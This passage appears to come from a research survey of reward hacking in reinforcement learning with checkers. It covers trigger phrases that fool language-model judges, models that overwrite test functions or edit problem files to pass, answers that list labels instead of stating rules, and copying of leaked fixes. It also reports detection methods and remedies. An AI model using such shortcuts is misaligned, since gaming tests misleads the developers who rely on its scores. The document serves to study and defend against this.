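False negatives can also make the formula's prediction wrong. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at the start it rejected almost every right answer and J was close to zero. The formula predicts almost no learning in this case, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both improved at arithmetic after a delay. A model can't get around a checker that rejects every answer in a whole subject, because no form of response earns a reward.

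A checker with a lower error rate at the start of training is not necessarily safer. Egashira and colleagues halved the range accepted by the checker that allowed approximate answers, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the true value. This checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because a one-sided range rewards consistent overestimation or underestimation.

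### Which triggers do the most damage?

To find out why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues measured how each one relates to doing the task well. They sampled responses from the untrained model, gave each its true advantage *A\**, computed with the correct checker, and averaged over the set *S* of responses that contain trigger *t*:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^{*}(y)$$

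This average is the trigger's conditional advantage. For example, if two of four rollouts are right, the right ones have a true advantage of +1 each and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in one right rollout and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33. The phrase tends to appear when the model fails, so rewarding it encourages whatever the model does in those rollouts.

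The team then did about 60 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. The conditional advantage and the initial frequency explained most of the outcomes. Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that the drop in pass@1 follows the product of the two. Egashira and colleagues never multiply them, but they give figures for four triggers that can be used to test the rule. For "reason step by", the product is −0.13 × 0.128 = −0.017.

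| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

The product correctly identifies "reason step by" as the worst trigger. The model trained on it kept repeating the prompt and never gave an answer. But the product doesn't measure the amount of damage well. When it doubles from −0.008 to −0.017, the final reward drops from about the clean level to almost nothing, and the two triggers with positive products did more harm than the one with the small negative product. The factors are more useful separately. A trigger with a positive conditional advantage tends to spread along with correct work and cause a plateau. A trigger with a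 negative conditional advantage causes collapse if it is frequent enough at the start. Otherwise, it tends to die out as the model learns to answer correctly without it.

A trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned the false reward 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse, then started to recover after about step 100, but ended below the clean level. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and trained almost normally. A simple explanation is that a trigger earns as much as a right answer only if it always works. At 50% it earns half as much, so training favors right answers once the model can produce them often enough. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a conditional advantage that is too low, but conditional advantage is computed from the true reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works.

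### Language models as judges

Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers, but language-model judges already have some. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found that these judges often accept a response that is only a symbol or a stock phrase introducing reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi, such responses passed an average of 80.6% of the time with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 14.6% with GPT-4o. When a policy was trained against a susceptible judge, 94.26% of its outputs consisted of a single opening phrase.

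Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from *AdvJudge-Zero*, where a policy trained on MATH problems against a judge that returned only pass or fail. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty responses, which became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five used the same judge and did not collapse, so whether a policy finds the flaw depends partly on chance.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to whether a policy will learn to exploit it during training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge mathematics answers. It did well in static tests, but in training the policy learned to get answers accepted by writing a single bracket or long meaningless text. The same model before fine-tuning was less accurate and had obvious flaws, yet the policy did not exploit it in their runs.

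*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes that training can reinforce a bad pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The paper multiplies these two rates to get the pattern's exposure. In an invented example with 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that makes up 3% of responses and passes 60% of the time produces 256 × 0.03 × 0.6 ≈ 4.6 false passes per step. Another that makes up only 0.5% of responses but passes 90% of the time produces about 1.2. The first should become common sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

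They tested this with seven judges and 14 patterns, such as empty symbols, gibberish and stock opening phrases. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it on data containing known amounts of each. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 training runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in 6 of those 12 runs, and the pattern the policy was most likely to produce was exploited first in 2. Exploitation typically began after a few hundred false passes. The explanation also fits the two judges of Huang and colleagues. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%.

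Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight tries. On such a problem, a false pass is often the only pass in its group, so GRPO gives it an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on the easy problems. Exposure predicts only the first pattern that training finds. Once most answers in each group use that pattern, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it.

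The artificial doses are the study's main weakness. In three control runs without them, the policy did not exploit the checker within 300 steps. A policy that rarely produces a pattern might still find it in a much longer run, but the experiment doesn't show that.

Judges can also fail when they do only part of the checking. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. Its checker requires exact matches for fixed details such as identifiers and uses a language model to judge free text. An agent they trained against the checker learned to overwhelm this judge, and they stopped it by adding a check on the text's style. They don't report how often this happened, so the case shows only that the problem also occurs outside mathematics.

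### Does training inherit these errors or amplify them?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes accepted errors more common or just preserves the ones that the starting model already made. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, set out the theory behind the second view. Suppose training reaches the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The probability of each response is then proportional to

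$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. All responses with the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time, a quarter of its passes are errors before training and a quarter are errors afterwards. Both answers become more common, at the expense of responses that fail.

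*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak and strengthened versions of real test suites for programming problems, with a preregistered analysis plan. The share of accepted errors fell slightly in one model family and stayed flat in the other two. Gupta and Joshi add that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but held-out accuracy by only 0.20, so the score was inflated even though accepted errors didn't become more common.

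In the results with keywords and judges, a trigger that began in a few percent of responses ended up in nearly all of them, which supports the opposite view. Real training doesn't have to preserve the proportions, because it takes limited steps, often with no penalty for drift, and each step changes parameters the model uses for every problem.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which accepted errors become a larger share of the passes. Let *s* with subscript G, H or N be the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of right responses, accepted errors or rejected responses. Let *p* be the overall pass rate and *q* the share of passes that are errors. For a checker that accepts every right response,

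$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)^{\top}(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^{2}\Big]$$

The second term is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour right responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right responses. If it is negative and large enough to outweigh the second term, accepted errors become a smaller share of the passes.

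In simulations, the outcome depended on what share of the passing answers were wrong at the start of training. When that share was 10%, correctness improved. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. In a test on a small language model, the checker compared only the last two digits of a longer answer, and each prompt contained a misleading hint with those two digits right. After GRPO, 99.4% of the responses passed, but only 2.2% were correct. This is an extreme case, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model to copy the hint often.

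Li and colleagues suggest that whether a study finds amplification might depend on how many problems have checkers that accept the same wrong answer. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training makes a wrong answer more likely on all of them when one checker accepts it, and less likely when one rejects it. Rejections on the other problems therefore counteract the reward for a wrong answer that passes on only one, but nothing counteracts it if the answer passes on every problem.

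One experiment varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer while keeping the overall false-positive rate constant. It used a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that answers 64 multiplication problems, small enough to compute the probability of every answer exactly. Before training, 12.8% of the answers that passed the checker were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64, the share rose to an average of 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.4% in the single-problem condition. The difference disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

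The average of 16.0% is not strong evidence of amplification by itself, because the ten runs behind it ended anywhere between 2% and 56%, and the median was slightly below the starting share. With a learning rate three times as large, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average. The relative effect is better established, because at every learning rate where training was stable, errors ended up as a larger share of the passes when they were widely accepted than when they were isolated.

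Li and colleagues hypothesize that training is more likely to find a checker's flaw when many problems share it. This could reconcile much of the evidence. A gap in one programming problem's tests usually lets through programs that are wrong in a way specific to that problem, whereas a stock phrase can make a judge accept wrong answers on every problem. Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis on a large model by varying how many problems share a flaw, but it seems the best available guide to which flaws a developer should fix first. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

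### Remedies tested during training

Some remedies correct the update and leave the checker unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two such corrections. Both assume that the checker's error rates depend only on whether the response is right. The backward correction replaces each reward *r* with (*r* − ρ⁺)/J, where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and J is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. With a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10%, a pass becomes (1 − 0.02)/0.88 = 1.11 and a fail becomes −0.02, which makes the average reward exactly 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones. The developer has to know both error rates, and dividing by J makes the updates very noisy when J is small.

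The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. It weights a passing response by ρ⁻ and a failing one by ρ⁻ − 1, here 0.1 and −0.9. A right response passes 90% of the time, so its average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. A wrong response has an average weight of 0.02 × 0.1 − 0.98 × 0.9 = −0.88, which is −J. On average, the update therefore pushes down the probability of wrong responses and doesn't push right ones in either direction. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected responses to a small language model.

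Both corrections have to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would cancel any shift or rescaling of a pass-or-fail reward. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward with real checkers. According to their survey, nobody had tested either correction against an exploitable false positive. There is little reason to expect either one to work there, because the error rate changes as the policy learns the trigger.

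Hardening the judge is a more direct defence. *AdvJudge-Zero* searched for strings that the judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses caused by false positives across two datasets. But a new search against the hardened judges found strings that still passed between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one pattern in each of four runs, the policy exploited a different one. In three of the four runs, it was the pattern they had predicted from exposure.

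Egashira and colleagues tried using the correct checker for some of the steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required it on every second step, and with less frequent use the model still collapsed, though a little more slowly. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed checker then passed every answer, so its steps produced no advantages and the model learned only from the steps with the correct checker.

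An oracle can also audit a sample of responses within each step. Moya and colleagues did this with some of the accepted responses, then adjusted the update to make the errors it found less likely without slowing the rise in the pass rate. In the digit task where ordinary GRPO ended at 2.2% correct, auditing every accepted response raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The audits were always right and the task had a single known shortcut, so a problem without these advantages would probably need more audits.

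### Comparing the checker with an oracle during training

A rising reward looks the same whether the policy is getting better or exploiting the checker. Moya and colleagues prove that if the checker gives identical marks in a case where every accepted response is right and a case where some are wrong, the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients recorded in training have the same distribution in both. No monitor that uses only those records can distinguish the cases. A person who reads the log and finds empty responses can tell them apart, but only by using knowledge about correctness that the checker lacks.

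The practical test is to have an oracle grade a sample of the policy's responses throughout the run and plot its average score beside the checker's. Huang and colleagues did this for their fine-tuned judge. Gupta and Joshi report that the two curves separated near step 450, so a run that ended earlier would not have revealed the problem.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with an exact oracle in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their policy model explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program could compute which features of the request had determined the decision. One flawed checker tested only whether the features the model cited were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize extra features. After 150 steps of training with this checker, its score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.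 Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs. In the flawed runs, the model learned to cite nearly every feature. Its explanations were not unusually long, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the change.

The comparison can also suggest that a checker isn't being exploited. In the same study, training with a language-model judge as the reward worked about as well as training with the exact checker, so a developer can't assume that every judge will be exploited.

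The sample doesn't have to be large. Lyu and colleagues examined 200 responses every ten steps, and counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong, accepted responses containing it was at least five percentage points above its starting value at two checks in a row. Measuring the rise matters because every judge makes some mistakes before training begins. The oracle also needs checking if it is a language model. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that also misled the stronger judge used as the oracle. In such a case, the scores from both judges would rise together.

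## How do models pass checks without solving the task?

A checker can work as intended and still pass a response that doesn't do what the developer wanted, because it tests only part of the task. A model can then satisfy the test by an easier route than the one intended. This differs from the problem in the previous section, where the checker gives wrong verdicts, as when a judge accepts an empty response.

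### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In an inductive logic task, the model gets labelled examples and has to find a general rule that explains them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) uses a benchmark of 1,000 such tasks. Each one describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one. Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the checker applies it to the trains and looks at the resulting labels instead of comparing the rule with a reference.

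In an invented miniature, there are four trains:

| Train | Cars | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Train 1 | Red short car, blue long car | East |
| Train 2 | Red long car | East |
| Train 3 | Blue short car | West |
| Train 4 | Green long car | West |

The intended answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". It covers trains 1 and 2 but not trains 3 and 4, so it passes. The answer "train 1 goes east, and train 2 goes east" produces the same labels and also passes, but it only copies the question and gives no direction for a fifth train.

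Helff and colleagues detect such lists with a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. The model answers the original task once, and the checker runs that answer as usual. A program then renames every train and car but keeps their colours, lengths and directions. In the miniature, trains 1 to 4 might become trains 27, 15, 31 and 8. The checker then runs the same answer on the renamed task. The rule about red cars still picks out the eastbound trains, now called 27 and 15, because it doesn't use names. The list refers to trains 1 and 2, which no longer exist, so it labels no train as eastbound and fails. An answer that passes the original task but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

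The method also catches lists disguised as rules. GPT-5 once wrote a rule that a train goes east if it has any car on a list of car names. The method would not catch a list that identifies each eastbound train by an unusual combination of colours and lengths, because the renaming doesn't change those. Testing the answer on new trains that follow the same hidden rule would catch most of these lists.

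The benchmark has four tiers of 250 tasks. Almost no model took shortcuts in the lowest tier, and the counts for the other three were as follows:

| Model | Hard tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts, easy | Shortcuts, medium | Shortcuts, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
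| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shortcuts became more common as tasks got harder and, for GPT-5 mini, as it was allowed to reason for longer. Shortcuts can also reverse how models rank. On the hard tier, the ordinary checker would pass GPT-5 nano on about 77% of tasks and GPT-5 on about 50%.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the GPT-4 models or in the Ministral models, which had no RLVR training, and they conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. The comparison between models only weakly supports this, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models with RLVR training took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks.

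Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the check on renamed tasks. In the first run, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept rising while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, ending about 3.5 points lower on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the two scores stayed together throughout. They ran each setup only once, but the remedy takes very little work, since the developer only has to rename the objects before checking the answer.

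### Tests that miss wrong programs

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the comparison of weak and strengthened tests from the previous section, used 250 tasks from MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems for beginners. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other rewarded programs that passed a separate, automatically generated set of about 105 tests per task. The two sets of runs were otherwise the same, and each used five random seeds.

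The weak tests gave the main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 8.37 points of extra training reward, but its final pass rate on 292 tasks kept out of training was 0.20 points lower than with the larger test set. The statistical upper bound on that loss was 0.75 points, within the preregistered tolerance of 1.5 points.

Some of the extra reward went to programs with real mistakes. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set. A review of all 2,821 such programs from the main model found that just under half were actually wrong. The rest failed because of a fault in the larger test set, a convention the task had not specified, or a time limit. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every rewarded program failed the larger test set, so these false passes received all of the positive advantage. Still, the share of false passes did not grow, as the previous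 section noted, nor did it grow in 800-step runs on two other model families, although a modest rise could have gone undetected in one of them.

The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, so the weak tests mostly failed to correct existing mistakes. The task with the most wrong programs had 55, all different from each other, which suggests that the model was not settling on a trick.

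Because the mistakes come from the untrained model, a developer can find the weak tests before training. The study sampled 16 programs per task from this model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the larger set. This share predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). On the 77 tasks flagged as having weak tests, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false passes. Training on the larger test set removed the inflated reward but improved the model very little. These results come from small models and short programs, and longer tasks may give a model more to exploit.

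*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined longer coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from open-source projects. The model has to write a patch that makes the project's tests pass. Rajan asked a language model, the attacker, to write patches that would pass without fixing the bug, then ran each passing patch and the project's own fix on a range of inputs. If the two behaved differently, the task counted as hackable. The hackability rate depended on the attacker as well as the tests. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks were hackable (22.4%). With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%, but it fell to 32.0% when the attacker, like a model in training, could not see part of the real fix.

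A patch can also behave differently from the real fix and still be correct. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the rates drop to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. An earlier version of the audit gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it counted the real fix as an exploit on three tasks. Gupta and Joshi quote a similar figure, 28.5%, from before the correction.

Rajan also looked at test-passing patches that developers had already used to fine-tune an open coding model, because an attack by a model asked to cheat doesn't show what an ordinary policy would do. Of the 873 patches that Rajan ran beside the real fix, a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong, and other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked these judgments. Rajan makes no claim about how much such patches harm training.

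Repairing the tests is difficult. A language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but of the tests that ran properly, 61.9% rejected the real fix. Training on them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. A useful test has to pass the real fix and fail the wrong patch, and a developer can check both by running it. By requiring both, Rajan obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the fine-tuning data.

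### Tests that the model can rewrite

Besides exploiting weak tests, a model can sometimes change the tests themselves. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models on programming problems from LeetCode, a website for interview practice, and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. The prompt did not mention that they could do this. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests, even if the model had written those tests itself.

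Both models went through the same three phases of training with all five random seeds. In roughly the first ten steps, many responses replaced the tests with other real tests, which the model's own program then failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with ones that checked nothing, and this soon became the most common behavior. By the end of training, when they had the chance, Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) tampered with the tests on 99.9% of new problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%.

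After training with access to the tests, Phi-4-mini could solve only 1.2% of LeetCode problems without gaming them, compared with 15.2% after the same training without access. It could still program, scoring 57.3% on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems, compared with 68.2% when trained without access.

Wu and Tang suspected that the return to tampering depended on how rarely honest attempts were rewarded. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering. Llama solved fewer and still returned to it. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, and both models returned to tampering sooner when the limit was lower.

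Their remedy uses the model's internal activations. They wrote pairs of sentences in which one describes taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other describes doing the job properly, and took the average difference between the activations for the two. The result is a direction in activation space, and a response's score is how far its activations lie along it. Let *z* be the score standardised within the group. If *z* is positive, the reward *r* becomes

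$$r' = r\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}\right)$$

where α sets the strength. Wu and Tang describe this as a discount, but at the strength they chose it is a penalty. With α at 1 and *z* at 1, a tampering response's reward of 3.5 shrinks to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that fails the tests. With α at 2, it becomes −1.62, and every response with an above-average score ends up with a negative reward. This probably explains why the tampering rate fell so sharply between the two settings, from 84.0% to 24.9%.

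| Training of Phi-4-mini | Tampering rate | LeetCode problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Access, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Access, shortcut direction removed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Access, penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Access, reward reduced by the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% |

Wu and Tang asked the judge only whether a response seemed to exploit the evaluator, and it suppressed tampering nearly as well as the activation method. One weakness of the activation method is that it compares each response with its group, so if every response in a group tampers, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing the permission is simpler than either remedy, and they granted it only to study the consequences.

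### How a few bad examples can start it

Permission to edit the tests is often not enough to make a model cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a test environment from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the tests, and it is rewarded when the tests pass. A separate program, not used in training, checks the model's expression against the original numbers and target, so the researchers know exactly when a pass is false.

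They trained eight models this way. Two learned to tamper, and the other six got better at the game. Then they added a common preliminary step, training each model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the tests. In about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, o4-mini had tampered with the files, sometimes after failing to find a real solution. After imitating this data, the models still almost never tampered. But once reinforcement learning began, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not tampered without the imitation step, peaked at tampering rates of 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and the smaller models tampered less than 20% of the time, if at all.

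To check that the share of bad examples was responsible, the team kept the dataset at 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved tampering. Three small models that had mostly not tampered before now learned to, though later when the share was 5%. Models also seem to learn a particular method from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the tests, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to tamper without any examples, changed the target number in the problem.

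The habit partly carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a language-model monitor flagged programs that merely reproduced the expected outputs of the visible tests. It flagged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing programs before any training and 38% after both stages. The monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so these figures are approximate.

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on this model. Removing the tampered solutions before the imitation stage worked best, keeping tampering near zero and giving the highest rate of honest success, about 78%. This requires a reliable correctness check, but only once and on a fixed dataset. Instructions not to modify the tests also reduced tampering, but they lowered the rate of honest success, and the stricter version lowered that rate to zero.

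A penalty for tampering worked better than instructions. In this environment, a false pass requires editing a file, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect it. A tampered pass earned 1 − *p* instead of 1, with *p* at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Larger penalties worked better, and the GRPO formula shows why, as well as where the method might fail. Suppose a group contains two honest passes, two tampered passes and four failures, and ignore the small reward for format. A tampered pass gets an advantage of +0.70 with *p* at 0.25, but −0.15 with *p* at 0.75. If the group instead contains two tampered passes and six failures, the tampered passes get +1.73 at any *p* below 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. The method therefore depends on the model solving a fair number of problems honestly.

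Other researchers have used the same environment to test remedies. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a reward learned from human demonstrations, a tenth of which contained tampering. The model nearly matched one trained on the true reward and tampered very little. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used a stronger checker on a limited number of responses, in both Countdown-Code and LeetCode problems. Before each of 16 training runs, it predicted whether the audits would hold tampering below 2% or leave it at 10% or more. Thirteen predictions were right, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds. If such forecasts hold up elsewhere, a developer could work out in advance how much auditing a run needs.

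### Why weak tests did little harm and writable tests did a lot

Tests pass some wrong programs in both the MBPP and LeetCode experiments. The results probably differ mainly because only the LeetCode setup gives the model a separate strategy that earns more reward than trying to solve the problem. On MBPP, a model that gets a false pass has usually just tried to solve the problem and made a mistake that the tests missed. Trying to make such mistakes would not earn more reward, since a correct program normally passes anyway. On LeetCode, the model can overwrite the tests instead of solving the problem, and this almost always works once it has learned to do it properly. Phi-4-mini solved about 15% of LeetCode problems after clean training, so tampering could earn a full reward several times as often.

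The strategies also differ in how widely they apply, which should matter if Li and colleagues' hypothesis from the previous section is right. A mistake that goes undetected by one task's tests doesn't help on the next task, while the same edit to the test function works on every task. Listing train labels also works on every task, and it became more common where finding a real rule was hardest.

Finally, the model has to find the strategy by chance or from examples. In Wu and Tang's runs, responses that replaced the tests were common from the first step. In Countdown-Code, most models did not find the strategy until they were given a few examples of it.

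This explanation comes from comparing studies that used different models, problems and rewards, so it is not a controlled result. The most direct evidence for it is the experiments on problem difficulty and on limiting honest reward, which suggest that easier training problems might sometimes prevent exploitation without any change to the checker.

### Answers left where the model can find them

A model can also pass by copying the solution. In coding tasks built from real projects, the fix often already exists, either in the project's stored history or on the internet. A copied patch is correct, so even a perfect check of the patch itself would accept it. To detect the copying, the developer has to look at how the model obtained the patch.

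*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 of its developers' own training environments leaked some form of the reference to the model, most often through feedback, tool results or error messages. In one well-known collection, each failed attempt returned the names of the hidden tests and whether each had passed. In another, 519 of 2,698 tasks still had the finished code in the project's main branch. The developers reduced the feedback to scores and counts, and kept the hidden tests out of the environment until the model submitted its work.

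*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the same behaviour in code-repair tasks, where agents downloaded published fixes. The developers compared the agents' stated intentions with their actions. Their combined remedies included cleaner environments, attempts to break each environment before using it, and audits throughout training.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

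In mathematics, an answer checker tests only the final answer, so a lucky guess passes. Most designers would presumably count that as a false positive, because guessing right on one problem doesn't help a model solve the next.

Random guesses pass more often when there are fewer possible answers. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so on average two out of eight rollouts pass and training reinforces them. At least one of the eight passes 90% of the time, so a problem the model can't solve at all will look like one it is beginning to learn. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, a random guess is right one time in a thousand, and guessing hardly matters in training. It can still matter in evaluation, because 1,024 random guesses include at least one right answer 64% of the time.

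A checker can also shrink the answer space by accident. For example, Moya and colleagues tested a checker that compared only the last two digits, so it could distinguish just a hundred classes of answer, however long the full answer was.

Random guessing alone should mostly slow learning. As an invented example, suppose that sound reasoning gives the right answer 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. If the reward is meant for sound reasoning, the false-negative rate is 5% and the false-positive rate is 10%, so the gap *J* from the previous section is 0.85. On yes-or-no questions, where unsound reasoning is right half the time, *J* falls to 0.45. It is still positive, so training should still favour sound reasoning, but with a weaker signal.

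A model can do better than chance by guessing the most common answer. If 60% of the answers in a dataset are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" passes 60% of the time. On problems where its reasoning succeeds only 40% of the time, training will favour the fixed answer, for the same reason that it favoured tampering on hard programming problems. A developer can detect this by rewording the questions so that the answers change, or by comparing the model's answers with the most common ones in the dataset. Asking for a value instead of a choice removes most of the incentive to guess.

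Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-pass@k in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* to measure sound reasoning directly. CoT stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. CoT-pass@k is calculated like pass@k, but a response counts only if both the answer and the working are right. For example, if two of eight responses have the right answer but only one of those also has sound working, pass@4 is 0.79 and CoT-pass@4 is 0.50. The researchers argue that rewarding right answers encourages sound reasoning, because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often. This is the case where *J* is positive, so the argument is strongest where answers are hard to guess and no shortcut produces right answers more often than sound reasoning.

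The measure also needs a judge, usually another language model, to check the working, and long mathematical arguments are hard to check. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that the models together were worth about two independent votes.

Rewarding the reasoning during training is even riskier. Process reward models are trained to score individual steps of a solution, so in principle they should penalise lucky guesses. But Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against such a model. Rewording the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward, so much of the gain had come from style. The style of the reasoning can't affect the reward when a checker scores only the final answer. In another study, using a process reward model's score as the reward for the whole response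 cut a policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%.

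## How often do the strongest current models game their checks?

Published rates of check-gaming for models from 2025 and 2026 range from 0% to 100%, and a single model can appear at both ends of that range. Outsiders usually get a commercial model only after its training has ended, so they can't watch gaming develop as they can in a small model they train themselves. Instead, they give the commercial model tasks that contain a shortcut and count how often it uses the shortcut. Much of the spread in rates comes from what each team counts as gaming and how it words the task.

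### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming with altered versions of two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (contest problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in real projects), in which the tests contradict the written task. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong value, for example that 7 is not a prime. In the conflicting version, the tests require two different results from the same call. The prompt includes instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if they look wrong. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions, so gaming can be counted without judging the program.

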